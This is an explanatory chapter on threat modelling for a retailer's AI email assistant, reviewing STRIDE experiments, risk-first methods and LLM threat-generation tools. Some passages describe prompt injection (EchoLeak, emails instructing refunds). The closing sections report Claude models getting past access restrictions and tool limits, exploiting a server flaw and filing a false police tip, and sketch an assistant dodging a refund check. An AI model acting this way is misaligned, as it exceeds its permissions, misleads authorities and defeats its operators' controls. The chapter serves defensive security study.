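Some versions of STRIDE consider a pair of communicating elements together. At the retailer, a team using one of these versions would examine the mail server passing an email to the prompt builder, rather than examining the mail server, the email and the prompt builder separately as in standard STRIDE. This might help with prompt injection, which depends on what one component sends and how another uses it.

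Tuma and Scandariato compared the two versions in an experiment with 110 students, *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018). Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated it with 45 students, who worked mostly in pairs on a home-monitoring system. The averages were:

| | 2018, per element | 2018, per interaction | 2022, per element | 2022, per interaction |
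|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per team | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The standard version came out slightly ahead in 2018 and slightly behind in 2022, but neither experiment found a statistically significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two versions were equivalent, meaning within half a correct threat per hour and 5% in precision, but could not show that they were. The replication didn't measure recall, and later papers disagree about whether the original experiment found a significant difference in it. Mbaka and Tuma mention one, while *Finding Security Threats That Matter* reports that there was none. (Tuma is an author of both.) Given these results, the retailer might as well use whichever version its team finds easier.

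In the 2022 experiment, longer lists did not always contain more correct threats. One two-person team listed 70 threats, of which seven were correct. Three other teams using the same version also found seven correct threats, with lists of only 8, 10 and 20. But among the teams that considered interactions, the one with the longest list, 40 threats, also found the most correct ones, with ten.

Mbaka and Tuma explain that at least one team in each group listed a huge number of threat types without saying how the threats could happen or what the team had assumed. The marking rules counted these entries as wrong even if they named a suitable element and threat type. The students were able to fill in the table without doing the analysis, and a busy team at the retailer could do the same.

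### Two teams at a vehicle manufacturer

Both versions of STRIDE in those experiments aim to be exhaustive. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* compares the standard version with a method in which analysts first decide what is important. Seven industry experts analysed a phone app that lets drivers and technicians install new software on a vehicle's internal computers.

Three participants used STRIDE element by element and planned to rank the threats afterwards. The other four, including a trainee in threat analysis, used a risk-first method called eSTRIDE. Each team had a facilitator, someone who knew the system and someone who knew security. The teams had one three-hour session for training and two more for the work, all in the same week.

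The risk-first team worked as follows.

1. It drew an ordinary data-flow diagram.
2. It added the assets to the diagram, showing where each one came from and went to, and which kind of protection mattered most for it.
3. It wrote down its assumptions about protections that were already in place.
4. It followed the high-priority assets from one end of the system to the other, looking only for threats to the protection that mattered. It skipped any element that it assumed was already secure.

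A team working on the mailbox assistant might make keeping customers' addresses secret a high priority. It would follow an address from the customer record through the lookup and the prompt to the reply, and ask at each point how the address could leak. It would not spend time on whether somebody could delete the address.

The teams' reports compared as follows.

| | STRIDE team | Risk-first team | Found by both |
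|---|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 | |
| Too thinly described to judge | 15 | 0 | |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Of these, high priority | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | |

The STRIDE team's list was twice as long as the risk-first team's but contained one fewer correct threat. The risk-first team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the STRIDE team found.

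#### What was wrong with the 15 thin entries

Both teams noted that information could leak through the phone app. The risk-first team described how an attacker could collect the data and what it would give them access to. The STRIDE team wrote, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." In the recordings, its members agreed that a phone could be hacked but didn't discuss how.

Thirteen of the 15 thin entries concerned low-priority threats. The risk-first team had discussed eight of the 15, thought of a possible attack in each case and decided that it wasn't feasible. It had skipped another six because of its method's rules. The remaining entry was a high-priority threat that the risk-first team had worked out properly, while the STRIDE team had looked in the right place but moved on too soon.

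This suggests that, with either method, the retailer could require someone to explain in a sentence or two how a threat would happen before it goes on the list. In both teams' recordings, people found high-priority threats while working out an attack or identifying a weakness.

#### What the risk-first team missed

The STRIDE team found six correct threats that the risk-first team didn't report, two of medium priority and four of low priority. In three cases, the risk-first team had skipped that part of the diagram. In the other three, it had considered the threat and judged the attack infeasible, but the researchers accepted the STRIDE team's version as realistic. Concentrating on important assets therefore led the risk-first team to leave out some correct threats, but none of the high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found.

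The risk-first team was also slower to start. It spent its first working session on the diagram and found one high-priority threat, while the STRIDE team found three in the same time. If both teams had stopped after three hours, STRIDE would have looked like the better method. A retailer with only 90 minutes should therefore keep the preparation short, or have the system owner mark the most important assets on the diagram before the session.

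#### Was it the method or the people?

The STRIDE team finished about an hour early. It could have spent that hour developing its 15 thin entries, so stopping early may explain part of the difference. Its system expert was half an hour late for the last session, and the others worked quickly in the meantime. The risk-first team had an extra member, and its members may have tried harder because they could tell that their method was new. Because only one team used each method, nobody can separate these effects from the effect of the method, and the researchers suspected that team dynamics had influenced how the teams worked.

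The researchers also had a stake in the result, because some of them had developed eSTRIDE. One of them marked the reports and assigned the priorities, although industry experts checked the marking. The study had no independent list of the system's high-priority threats, so the risk-first team's eight could be nearly all of them or only a small share.

In 2021, Tuma and colleagues published a longer version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, covering two teams at each of two automotive organisations in different countries, with 15 participants in total. It reports the same pattern. The two methods produced the same number of threats in a given time, but people using the risk-first method found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect. A similar result at a second organisation makes it less likely that one unusual team explains the pattern, but four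 teams are still very few, and people who had developed eSTRIDE were involved in both comparisons.

### Three methods for AI systems

None of these experiments covered threats specific to AI. The July 2026 trial by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues is closer to the retailer's situation. They searched the research literature, narrowed 337 papers to eight that described suitable methods, and chose three of those methods to apply to the email-processing system. Of the three, the AI-as-a-Service framework is the one built on STRIDE. ADMIn covers attacks on an AI system's datasets, models and inputs. The ThreatFinderAI tool partly automates the search for threats, using sources such as MITRE ATLAS.

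The table shows which methods identified each of the nine OWASP risks that applied to the system, with examples from the mailbox assistant.

| OWASP risk | Methods that identified it | Example in the mailbox assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI | An email tells the assistant to pay a refund |
| Sensitive information disclosure | All three | A reply contains another customer's address |
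| Data and model poisoning | All three | Someone plants a false refund policy in the internal documents |
| Unbounded consumption | All three | Thousands of long emails run up the supplier's bill |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | None | The supplier provides a model that someone has tampered with |
| Improper output handling | None | The tool handler acts on the model's output without checking it |
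| Excessive agency | None | The assistant can pay refunds without approval |
| System prompt leakage | None | A customer gets the assistant to repeat its instructions |
| Misinformation | None | The assistant says that a recalled heater is safe |

All three methods missed the same five risks. To find them, a team has to think about suppliers, permissions and what happens to the model's output, as well as attacks on the model and its data. This weakens the claim that enumeration does not depend on imagination, because it depends on the imagination of whoever wrote the categories. If the categories leave out excessive agency, a team can fill in every row without asking whether the assistant should be able to pay refunds at all. A team that started from the refund money would probably ask that early, but the trial did not include such a team.

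The comparison is fairly coarse because it shows in which categories a method found threats, but not how many separate threats it found in each or how serious they were. It also covers only the AI-assisted processes and the data flowing in and out of them, so it leaves out ordinary weaknesses such as stolen staff passwords.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods on seven points. They had not used the methods. ThreatFinderAI got the highest ratings on every point, including the effort it would take to use regularly. ADMIn got the lowest ratings for identifying relevant threats. The researchers suggest this was because one of its three parts covers attacks on models, while the company rents its models from a supplier. All three methods did worst on threats that arise from how people and technology interact.

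The threats in the report that the developers found most valuable were prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said of leaks through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". This is a good reason to give a team some kind of list, at least when its members are new to AI security. Before they would adopt a method, though, the developers wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to their ticket system, and they did not ask for a longer list.

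### How researchers decide what counts

These studies' precision figures are hard to compare because the researchers marked threats differently. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* gives both industrial teams a precision of 1 because neither reported a threat that was definitely wrong. That figure leaves out the STRIDE team's 15 thin entries. If the researchers had counted them as wrong, as Mbaka and Tuma did with incomplete entries, the STRIDE team's precision would have been 12/27, or 0.44. That is close to the 0.40 that students averaged with the same method. The professionals may have been better than the students, but these figures don't show that.

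A reference list made by experts can also favour the method it came from. Scandariato and colleagues accepted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the STRIDE catalogue, so a student who thought of a real threat outside the catalogue would have lost marks for it. In a test of the mailbox assistant with the same rule, a support clerk who pointed out that customers lie about cracked lamps might get no credit, since the lie involves no technical attack. A fairer test would pool the threats from all the teams, add any that came to light later, and have people judge how much each threat mattered without knowing which method had produced it.

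### Results after the sessions

A threat model is only useful if somebody acts on it, but most studies end when the teams hand in their reports. In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues followed what happened next at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. They taught threat modelling to 25 of its 67 employees, none of whom had used it before.

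The employees learned Center of Gravity, a risk-first method with military origins. Each person began with an objective from their own job and identified the one asset that everything else depended on. They then asked what that asset needed in order to work, what could stop it from working, and who or what could cause that. They finished with a plan of defence. After an hour of group training, each employee applied the method in a one-on-one session with a researcher, taking about 37 minutes on average.

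Together they proposed 147 defensive measures. They judged that 33% were new, 31% would improve existing defences and the rest were already in place. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats in them, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. After 30 days, 21 employees said they had implemented at least one of their measures.

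The researchers returned to the records after 120 days and measured the effects of three changes.

- The organisation had installed monitoring software on 1,331 devices that previously had none. It detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical.
- It had added a second login step to 80 accounts. This stopped attempts to take over five accounts with special privileges.
- It had invited outside researchers to look for flaws for 24 hours. They found three unknown flaws in a public web server, which the organisation then fixed.

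These are real improvements, and better evidence of usefulness than a count of threats on paper. The organisation's lead engineer for the monitoring software said that all 541 attempts could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but nobody knows how many would have. The employees had volunteered, so they may have been keener than their colleagues. There was also no comparison group, and attention from researchers and managers could have prompted some of the same changes without any threat modelling.

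The study can't show whether a complete list would have worked better, because nobody at the organisation tried to make one. But the organisation already followed compliance standards, and many of the employees' proposals, such as the second login step, were well-known precautions that it had not yet adopted. Thirty-seven minutes spent on one important asset was enough for some employees to notice and argue for these precautions.

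## Can software and language models draw up the list?

In the experiment by Scandariato and colleagues, each team of students spent about 25 person-hours on a STRIDE analysis and still missed most of the threats. Software can now write a longer list in minutes or seconds, which weakens the complaint that listing every threat takes too long. Somebody still has to check the list.

Suppose a tool gives the retailer 200 possible threats to the mailbox assistant, and 60 of them are real. At five minutes per entry, checking the list takes nearly 17 hours. The time spent for each real threat is

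minutes per real threat = minutes per entry ÷ precision

The precision here is 0.3, so finding each real threat takes about 17 minutes. If the tool then adds 100 more entries and only five are real, finding each of those five takes the team 100 minutes. That might be worthwhile if one of them is serious, but the team can't know this in advance. When a list takes almost no effort to write, most of the work is checking which entries are true of this particular system.

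### How the tools work

The oldest kind of tool follows fixed rules. In the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, the team draws a data-flow diagram and gives each element a type, and the tool looks up the known threats for that type. For an email that crosses a trust boundary, it might list "tampering". The same diagram always produces the same list, so the team can easily see what a change to the diagram has added.

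Traditional tools tend to produce terse entries. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues contrast a typical one, "User can be spoofed", with an entry from a language model, in which an attacker fools a face-recognition login with a good photograph or video of the user. The language model's entry describes a specific attack that a tester can try.

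Other tools read source code. Leath and Huang (2026) describe one they built, TITO, in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*. It searches a project's code for signs of an agent, such as calls to a language model, lists of tools and stored memory, then works out how data moves between them. They ran it on an agent that could run commands, change files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. It traced a user's message into the prompt and the model's output to the tools. It found no permission check along that path, a weakness the mailbox assistant also has.

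TITO also produced 204 recommended remedies, so the team would still have a lot to read. Leath and Huang do not compare the nine threats with an expert's list, so the demonstration does not show how many threats TITO missed.

A code-reading tool examines the system as the engineers built it, including connections they forgot to draw. But it needs code, which may not exist at the design stage, and it misses anything that isn't in the code, such as support staff approving large refunds without reading the emails. TITO covers only the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers.

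Language models can work from a written description, a diagram or a whole repository (a project's stored code and related files). The simplest method is to paste a description into a chatbot and ask what could go wrong. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *ThreatForest*, describe a more elaborate system from Amazon, which divides the work among several agents:

1. One agent reads the repository and summarises its services, logins and data flows. A person can correct the summary, and a second agent asks about anything unclear.
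2. Another agent writes threats in a fixed form that names the attacker, their access, the action and the consequences. A person can remove threats, reorder them or ask for others.
3. For each threat, the system draws an attack tree, matches the steps to ATT&CK techniques and suggests remedies.

Ordinary code checks the results at each stage. It can reject a threat to a component that isn't in the summary, but it can't check whether a threat is real.

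Combining code analysis with a language model may work better than either alone. *ACaM* (2026) combines them to identify what an agent can do. Across its ten basic test agents, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81 for the language model alone, 0.94 for code analysis alone, and 0.97 for the combination. The gain was largest on one agent where code analysis scored 0.66, the language model 0.72, and the combination 0.89.

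### How well do they do?

*ThreMoLIA*, a 2025 proposal for such a tool, says there was no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model. Researchers have therefore made their own reference lists, and a tool's score depends heavily on which list they use.

An early example, *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024), used the Microsoft tool to generate threats for 50 sample banking systems and checked the samples by hand. A reference list made this way favours a language model that imitates the Microsoft tool.

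In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) compared 56 threat models from six language-model tools with lists made by people, representing both novices and experts. The threat models covered two systems that involved biometric logins. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the people's, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. Prompting mattered about as much as the underlying models' reasoning ability. The researchers used software to match threats by comparing the meaning of sentences, so they may have missed some that described the same attack in different words.

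Results were much better in a test based on known weaknesses. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used two applications deliberately left insecure for training. AzureGoat is a cloud system with seven known weaknesses. VulnBank is a banking application with 63, including ten in its AI customer support. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of both to the Microsoft tool and to ThreMoLIA, by then a working tool running on GPT-5. An expert counted how many of the weaknesses each tool's list covered.

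| Application | Microsoft tool | ThreMoLIA, without extra documents | ThreMoLIA, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 4 of 7 (57%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| VulnBank | 35 of 63 (56%) | 46 of 63 (73%) | 58 of 63 (92%) |

The Microsoft tool missed all ten AI weaknesses in VulnBank. It also covered only 35 of the other 53, compared with 48 in ThreMoLIA's best result, so the language model's advantage was not limited to AI weaknesses.

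That best result merged two lists that ThreMoLIA had produced from different amounts of project documentation. One covered 54 weaknesses and the other 52, with 48 in common. Running a language model more than once can therefore find more weaknesses, though it also gives the team more to read.

The percentages measure only recall. The researchers did not count irrelevant threats against either tool, so a long, vague list could have scored well. They also developed ThreMoLIA themselves. GPT-5 might have learned about the two public applications during training, although they renamed both to reduce this risk. Even so, the test is good evidence that a language model can cover most of the known weaknesses in a small system from its design documents.

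Leo and colleagues measured quality instead. They ran ThreatForest with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, on seven sample applications. Other language models rated the threats, attack trees and remedies, and average scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.68, between "acceptable" (0.5) and "good" (0.75). The study had no reference list of threats, so these scores do not show how many ThreatForest missed. It produced exactly 12 threats for every application, from travel booking to healthcare analytics, which suggests that the number came from the tool's design rather than the systems.

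ThreatForest did much worse at matching attack steps to ATT&CK. It converts each step d and each technique t into a list of 768 numbers, e(d) and e(t), and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = e(d) · e(t) ÷ (‖e(d)‖ ‖e(t)‖)

It then picks the technique with the highest similarity. The raters judged only 29% of the 1,683 matches defensible. One "step" was just that an insider already had permission to use a database, and ThreatForest matched it to a technique for running code in the cloud. ThreatForest was supposed to discard weak matches, but its threshold was so low that almost every step got a match. When the researchers instead had the language model do the whole job in a single request, 63% of the matches were defensible.

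None of this gives a good figure for time saved. TITO's three seconds are computer time, and Adamov and colleagues leave measuring the analyst's time and effort to future work. ThreatForest's attack trees averaged 241 steps per application, which would take a person about eight hours to check at two minutes a step.

### Can people spot the false threats?

If software writes the list, the result depends on how well people can check it. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, planned an experiment on this and piloted it with 41 master's students. Each student read about two common software tasks, updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying a program on Kubernetes. For each task, the student tried to pick out the realistic threats from a list of ten, five of which were false. Some students had a data-flow diagram, some could consult ChatGPT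 (GPT-3.5 Turbo), some had both and some had neither.

| Help available | Real threats accepted, of 10 | False threats accepted, of 10 | Correct judgements, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The last column follows from the other two. ChatGPT seems to have made students more willing to accept any threat, real or false. Students with only ChatGPT made about as many correct judgements as students with no help. Students with both ChatGPT and a diagram did little better than the ten correct judgements expected from guessing.

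All 21 students with access to ChatGPT took its first piece of advice. Only two had hands-on security experience, so they may have had little basis for questioning it. The groups had only about ten students each, and the model is now very old. An earlier pilot, *New experimental design to capture bias using LLM to validate security threats* (2024), found that ChatGPT rated false threats as realistic even when the stated assumptions ruled them out. A current model might make fewer such mistakes, but people would still have to notice the rest.

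Checking threats needs local knowledge. In the student experiment, one suggested threat was that an attacker with no account could submit code to the GitHub repository. The researchers counted this as false because GitHub lets owners set rules that would block it. But the rules only work if the owner has turned them on, and somebody has to look that up.

Mbaka and Tuma intended to repeat the experiment with professionals, but do not appear to have published results on language-model advice. A larger experiment, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues' *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (2025), tested only diagrams. In it, 98 students in two countries tried to separate real threats from invented ones. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between components, a data-flow diagram made no significant difference to their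 accuracy, although they considered it more useful. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, related work by Mbaka's group found that written descriptions of the system and its threats sometimes help more than the diagram when people check whether an analysis is complete. The retailer's reviewers should therefore have written details, such as which records the tool handler can open, beside the diagram.

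### Objections to model-written lists

Shostack worries that people will believe false threats because language models sound confident. In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he adds that the output is usually tedious, so readers get bored and check it carelessly. In a 2026 post, *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, he calls one credible-looking AI answer "frankly, a bad threat model".

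One remedy is to test each finding. OpenAI's Codex Security builds a threat model from a repository, uses it to look for weaknesses, and tries to reproduce them in an isolated copy of the system. In *Codex Security now in research preview*, OpenAI reports that false-positive rates fell by more than half during the trial period. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 80% to just under 40% or from 10% to just under 5%. Tests like these can show that the mailbox assistant's code accepts somebody else's order number, but not whether a customer's former partner is likely to write in.

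Generic entries are a different problem because they can be true but useless. In an example from Verreydt and colleagues, a tool called STRIDE-GPT listed the logging of login attempts as a threat, although logging is a precaution. They suggest that a useful description should identify a design flaw and a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and fit the specific system. "Prompt injection could compromise the assistant" would fail this test. A more useful entry would be "An email can make the assistant open a stranger's record, because the tool handler accepts any order number", which identifies the flaw to fix.

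Giving the model more information may help, but only up to a point. In the VulnBank test, ThreMoLIA did better with some extra documentation than with none, but slightly worse with more. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Appsec Roundup* (2025) points out that small changes in wording can also have large effects. A retailer that wrote its own prompts would need to test them on systems whose threats it already knew. That can take a lot of work. Shostack estimates that the work behind *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a test of whether language models can threat model cloud systems, took a person-year or more.

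Much of what matters to the business is not in the documents. ThreatForest's question-asking agent and Codex Security's editable threat model let users add it. If a user changes the severity of a finding, Codex Security can take the change into account next time. But what these features add depends on who uses them. If an engineer answers all the questions alone, the tool will still lack what the support clerk knows about refund fraud.

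Some companies will not want to send their designs to an outside service, especially since the finished threat model describes their weaknesses. Leo and colleagues assume that the user trusts the model's provider. Codex Security analyses a temporary copy of the code in an isolated container, according to Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code*. That limits the exposure, but the code still leaves the company. TITO avoids the problem by running on the user's own computer. The retailer already sends customers' emails to its model supplier, so sending a diagram under the same contract may add little risk, but that contract does not cover an employee who pastes the diagram into a personal chatbot account.

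The hardest objection to test is that a team may lose the understanding it would have gained by doing the work. Shostack mentions software understanding and workforce development as concerns but does not explore them. If the retailer's engineers receive a finished list, they may never talk to each other and discover that they disagree about where the assistant stores old emails. Shostack has doubts about accuracy, but he accepts that a language model might improve security where the alternative is no threat modelling or threat modelling by untrained people.

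### Dividing the work

It makes sense for software to propose threats and keep the list up to date, while people decide which are real and what to do about them. The retailer's team would first write its own notes, as it did before consulting a catalogue, and the software would then suggest additions. For each one, the software should name the place on the diagram, describe the attack in a sentence or two, and state the fact that would make the threat impossible. For example, the assistant can't be made to rewrite the refund policy if the document store is read-only, which an engineer can check in a minute.

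Software has a clearer advantage in keeping the list current, since few teams will repeat a long session after every change. TITO can compare two versions of the code and show only the threats that a change introduces. Leath and Huang found critical problems in every tool-using agent they scanned, so developers would soon ignore a full list repeated after each change. If an engineer let the assistant book couriers, the tool could flag the new route by which addresses leave the company. If the supplier replaced the language model, the tool might miss it, since the retailer's own code could stay the same.

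Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement but not the whole. Adamov and colleagues tested what the software proposed, and Mbaka and Tuma tested how students judged a ready-made list. Leath and Huang say that developers add more checks once they see the threats in each change, but give no measurements. The scores for ThreatForest do not compare a team that used its review stages with one that worked unaided. OpenAI describes Codex Security as a complement to rule-based code scanners.

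The retailer can test its reviewers with the method from the student experiment. Before a review, the facilitator adds five false threats to the generated list, each contradicting something the team can look up. If the reviewers accept three of them, they are probably accepting some of the software's mistakes too, and need more time or better information before they turn the list into tickets.

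## What goes wrong when unlikely threats are set aside?

Reviewers who accept a false threat waste some of the team's time, but rejecting a real one can do much more harm. A team that concentrates on credible threats may miss a real one when the system is so busy that rare events happen often, when an attack is too new to have a record, when the harm involves no attacker, or when an attack becomes easier after the team has rated it.

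### Rare events in a busy system

Suppose an AI service handles a billion interactions a day, and one in a million goes badly wrong. The service then has

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000

serious failures a day. The retailer's mailbox assistant is far smaller. If it answers 2,000 emails a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once every 500 days. Even so, the chance of at least one in the first year would be about 52%.

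An average can also hide the conditions in which a failure is much more common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models had done, for cases like those it already knew about, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. The search found four, or about one in 120 million. But three of the four came from a group of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. The rate in that group was about one in 47,000, more than 2,500 times the overall rate.

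The retailer could miss a similar pattern among its customers. Microsoft points out that models perform differently across languages and dialects. Suppose the assistant misreads one email in 10,000, and all the misread emails are in a language that accounts for 1% of the mail. People who write in that language would have one in 100 of their emails misread.

A team that focuses on credible threats can deal with much of this by estimating how many times a year a failure would occur across the whole system and asking which customers or conditions would account for most of the cases.

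### Can a team rank threats by impact alone?

Risk managers have traditionally multiplied a threat's impact by its likelihood. In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft argues that this does not work for very large systems, because multiplying a severe harm by a tiny probability gives a falsely reassuring result. It proposes instead setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to shape the response. A rare but severe failure may go to a person for review, while a frequent one needs automatic controls.

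Here are two threats to the mailbox assistant, with invented numbers.

| | The assistant pays a refund twice | A violent former partner learns a customer's address |
|---|---|---|
| How often | 1 in 1,000 emails | 1 in 10 million emails |
| Cases a year, at 2,000 emails a day | 730 | 0.073 |
| Cost to the retailer per case | $20 | $200,000 |
| Average cost a year | $14,600 | $14,600 |

Multiplication gives the two threats the same score, although the first is a nuisance and the second could get somebody killed. Microsoft's rule ranks the address threat first. The scores tie because an average treats one catastrophe as equal to 10,000 small losses, and because the retailer's compensation bill is a poor measure of the harm to the customer. The number of emails doesn't explain the tie, since the figures already account for it.

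The second half of the rule, which leaves rare threats to human review, needs more care. Duplicate refunds are frequent, so an automatic check should block them. The address leak is rare, but an employee who reads the reply after the assistant has sent it cannot take the address back. The retailer should therefore also ask whether the harm is reversible. Microsoft recommends human approval before irreversible actions, though restricting recipients would take less work here.

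Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, still recommends a score that combines impact, likelihood and the organisation's tolerance for risk. In one example, indirect prompt injection rates high for a chatbot used in recruitment and low for one that summarises internal documents. That seems sensible, since strangers write CVs and colleagues write most internal documents. A team that considered only the worst possible result might rate both high.

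Ranking threats by impact alone would soon make the list of urgent threats endless again, because with enough imagination almost any fault can end in disaster. For example, a flood of spam could delay the reply to a customer who has asked about a recalled heater, and she could leave it on overnight and burn down her house. To keep spam off the list of most urgent threats, somebody has to ask how likely each of those steps is. Ranking also only orders the threats already identified, and Microsoft does not say when to stop looking for more. It asks for an explicit response plan for every identified threat, so at ten minutes a plan, 200 threats would take about 33 hours.

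The rule is easier to follow if the team ranks outcomes instead of threats. The retailer has perhaps six outcomes it could not tolerate, such as an injury to a customer or the theft of every customer record, and it can write a response plan for each. The team lists any threat that leads to one of these outcomes by a path somebody can describe, however rare the threat seems. It then uses feasibility to help decide which paths to block first.

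### Working back from a catastrophe

AI developers do something similar for disasters that have never happened. They begin with the outcome and ask what would have to happen just before it, then repeat the question until they reach something a model or a person could do with the access they have. In each resulting scenario, they look for a step that a test can rule out or a safeguard can block.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) takes this approach to what the company calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model will take actions by itself that contribute significantly to "later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic argues that its summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of this kind. The report leaves out scenarios in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central role, so a finding of low sabotage risk does not cover the risk from criminals who use the same models.

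The method resembles an attack tree, but the top of the diagram is a harm instead of an attacker's goal, so accidents belong in it too. The retailer's team might start with "a violent former partner finds a customer's new home". To do that, he would need either the address or some other way to find the house. The team has already considered how he might get the address from a reply. When the team asks about other ways, somebody remembers that the assistant sends parcel-tracking links, and that the courier's page shows the van's route on a map. A filter that searches replies for addresses would let the link through.

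Outcome-first work does not need a record of past cases, which makes it useful for rare harms. It can also mislead, because a detailed scenario feels more convincing than a vague one even though each added step makes it less likely. The team should look for the least plausible step in each scenario before spending money on that scenario.

Critics often say that AI developers seldom publish the causal steps between a model's abilities and a catastrophe. If a developer reports only that a model did badly on a certain test, outsiders cannot tell which step the test was supposed to rule out, or whether the catastrophe could happen without that step. Developers can reply that a detailed scenario might help somebody carry it out, which is a good reason to withhold technical instructions but a weaker reason to withhold the general order of events.

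Outside reviewers can see more than the public, and preparing material for them can expose errors. Anthropic's first scan for the cybersecurity incidents missed a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access. The company noticed these transcripts while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and then found the fourth incident among them. The retailer has less reason for secrecy inside its own company, so it can write down every step and ask the support staff which ones look wrong.

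### Attacks that nobody has recorded

A team that requires a past example of each threat will dismiss every new kind of attack. The researchers who discovered EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider extract confidential information from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, described it as the first of its kind. A team that looked for earlier cases in 2024 would presumably have found none.

A threat can be credible before anyone has tried it. In 2024, someone who knew that Copilot put emails from strangers and confidential files into the same prompt could have described most of the EchoLeak attack path in a sentence, without knowing how to get past the filters. Catalogues of attacker techniques would have helped less, because new attacks take time to appear in them.

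A short record of safe operation is weak evidence too. Suppose the assistant has handled 10,000 emails in its first five days without a known incident. If p is the chance of an incident per email and n is the number of emails, the largest p that fits this record reasonably well comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Here p is about 3 in 10,000. At 2,000 emails a day, the assistant could have an incident about every two days. The formula also assumes that future emails will resemble past ones and that the team would notice an incident. A fraudster who discovers the assistant next week would make the first assumption false.

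Teams can shorten the delay by reacting to research as well as to crimes. Sotiropoulos gives several examples of news that should lead an organisation to review its safeguards. In one, threat reports describe a sudden rise in prompt injections that use emoticons to get past safety measures. In another, a research paper demonstrates a new way to jailbreak a model, and the developer adds protection without waiting for an attack.

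None of this helps with attacks whose mechanism nobody on the team can imagine, so for those the retailer has to rely on defences that work whatever the cause.

### Harm with no attacker

"Who would want to do this?" is a useful question about fraud, but it can lead a team to dismiss harm that nobody wants. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites and servers:

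- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using services that shorten web addresses to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

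Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved killing and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description. The tip went to spam, and no investigator received it. Philadelphia's police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

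Bot Mutiny also quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions has the same weakness as a list of every threat, because anything its writers forget remains possible. A list of permitted actions is safer, because if the retailer forgets to permit something useful, a customer waits for an employee and an engineer can add the permission later. Code outside the model should enforce the list, as with the refund limit.

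A test that sends a model to random web pages would be hard to run with a short list of permitted actions. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic instead switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. The mailbox assistant has only a few tools, so a list of permitted actions suits it better.

The team can keep accidents on the list without imagining every one by naming the assistant itself as a possible source of harm. For each tool, someone asks what the assistant might do if it tried too hard to finish the job. Suppose the tool handler refuses a second refund on order 4471. The assistant, still trying to satisfy the customer, refunds the same $64 against an older order. Every check passes because the card is correct, the amount is below the price paid, and the older order has not been refunded before.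 A limit on refunds per customer would catch this.

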